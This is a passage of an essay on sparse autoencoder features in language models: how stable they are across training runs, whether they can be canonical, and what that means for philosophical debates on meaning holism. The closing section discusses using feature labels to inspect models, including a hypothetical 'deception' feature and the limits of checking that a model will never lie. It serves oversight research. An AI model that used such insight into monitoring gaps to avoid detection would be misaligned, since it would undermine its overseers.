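The smaller runs reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the full one, so Ghosh and colleagues conclude that two autoencoders can do the same job with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that more training improved stability up to a point, but about 8 per cent of the features were still unstable after 10 billion vectors. In their study, the standard type of autoencoder was much more stable, with 81 per cent of its features stable and under 1 per cent unstable, but it reconstructed the activity less accurately.

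Changing the number of features also raises the question of whether any number is the right one. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into others. They tested for completeness by adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder for GPT-2, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 features of a smaller one.

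Larger autoencoders captured more, but their features were not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder to break down the directions of 49,152 features into combinations of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein was broken down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions.

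The components of the Einstein feature include being German, being a scientist and a capital E. Someone could have the concept EINSTEIN without knowing that Einstein was German or a scientist, and the capital E is not a fact about him. A holist may still see the feature as evidence that the concept consists of its connections with other concepts. Fodor would say that the breakdown shows what the model associates with Einstein, and that nothing in it makes the feature stand for him and not for some other German scientist. Fodor and Lepore's demand for a line between meaning and collateral information applies to these components just as it did to Churchland's axes.

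### New training runs and different models

In all these experiments, researchers retrained the autoencoder but left the language model unchanged. Retraining the language model would be a better analogy for two people with different upbringings.

The evidence from retrained networks is mixed, since Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks agreed much more closely than Townsend's small face networks. Shea cites work from 2000 by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task developed quite different arrangements. On Shea's theory, such networks can still have clusters with the same contents if the same properties unite the samples in each. To extend this comparison to language models, researchers would have to train a model several times from different starting weights, analyse each version several times, and check whether features differ more between versions than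 between analyses of one version. Without the repeated analyses, they could mistake the autoencoder's instability for a difference between the models.

Comparisons between different models can also overstate how well their features agree. Paulo and Belrose learnt from researchers at DeepMind that the autoencoders in a well-known collection for the Gemma 2 models all started from the same random weights. This may have produced some of the agreement that other researchers had found when matching features between neighbouring layers of those models.

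According to Ghosh and colleagues, Michael Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features are similar even across different language models. Like the convergence of whole activation spaces, this result concerns how features are arranged as a group. It gives some support to Churchland's idea that two systems can have a similar conceptual layout, but a similar layout does not guarantee that each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other. Any counterparts that exist may be as hard to identify as the unstable features within a single model.

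### A poor tool or holistic concepts?

When two autoencoders find different features in the same language model, the model's concepts have not changed between the analyses, so the difference cannot be evidence that the concepts are unstable. The model may have definite features that the method fails to find, as it failed to find the 20 known features in the artificial data. Or the model may use a region of the space in which no set of directions is more real than another. Neither possibility is meaning holism, which is a claim about what fixes a concept's content.

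To decide between the first two possibilities, researchers can compare tools that make different assumptions. They might look for BLUE with a sparse autoencoder, a classifier trained on labelled examples of blue things, and cluster analysis. If the tools find nearly the same direction, researchers can intervene on it to check whether the model uses it. Replacing BLUE with RED should change the model's answers about an object's colour but not about its shape. The RAVEL test, which Ghosh and colleagues used, similarly gives higher scores to interventions that change one attribute and preserve the others.

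| Finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| One tool's features vary, but another finds directions that recur and pass intervention tests in new contexts | The model has definite features, and the first tool is poor |
| Every tool finds different directions in the same region, and interventions on each set work equally well | The region is real, but its division into features is ours |
| All the tools agree on a feature, but its effects change whenever the model learns about unrelated things | The feature's role depends on much of what else the model knows |

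Only the last finding would bear directly on holism, and it requires testing a model before and after it learns something. Researchers could teach a model new facts about Guadalajara, then check whether intervening on its NEBRASKA feature still had the same effects on its answers about flatness or winters. If it did, collateral information would threaten the concept less than Fodor and Lepore's argument suggests. Otherwise, a connectionist who identified concepts with what features do would have to accept that the concept had changed.

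Even perfectly stable features would not refute a committed holist, because a feature that stays the same need not keep the same content. The NEBRASKA direction might stay exactly where it was and keep all its old effects while the directions around it moved. Its meaning has then changed if meaning depends on position among other concepts, but if meaning depends on a causal link to Nebraska, only the model's beliefs have changed. We can find out by experiment which features persist, but we need a theory of content to decide whether a persisting feature is still the same concept.

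### What an inspector may conclude from a label

These questions matter in practice because people would like to check what a language model represents before they rely on it. Another language model usually labels the features. It looks at the passages that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. If the predictions are accurate, an inspector can use the label to judge when the feature tends to be active, but this does not establish that the model has the concept named in the label.

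Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activity of a version of GPT-2 that had random weights and had learnt nothing, and still found features whose labels could score well. Hardly any of these features reappeared from run to run, which distinguished the random network from a trained one. Researchers should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check that a feature reappears before trusting its label. Even features with similar positions in two runs may still get different labels. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of two matched features with a middling similarity, one labelled as medical vocabulary and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

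Suppose an inspector finds a feature labelled "deception" that recurs in autoencoders of different sizes and from different training runs. If strengthening it makes the model deceive in situations unlike those used to write the label, and suppressing it makes the model honest, the inspector has good evidence that the feature contributes to deceptive behaviour. The feature might still stand for something broader, such as fiction or role-play. To test this, the inspector would need cases that involve deception or fiction but not both, such as a lie in a business letter and an honest answer inside a story.

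If the feature does not activate, the inspector can conclude much less. A more specific feature may have activated in its place, as a feature for "lion" can replace the one for words that start with L, or the autoencoder may be too small to have the relevant feature. A model's overall accuracy is a poor check for missing features, because a feature that matters only in rare situations has little effect on it. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers might verify that a model will never lie by listing all its features. That would require a complete list, but the autoencoders Paulo and Belrose trained on a single model produced different lists.
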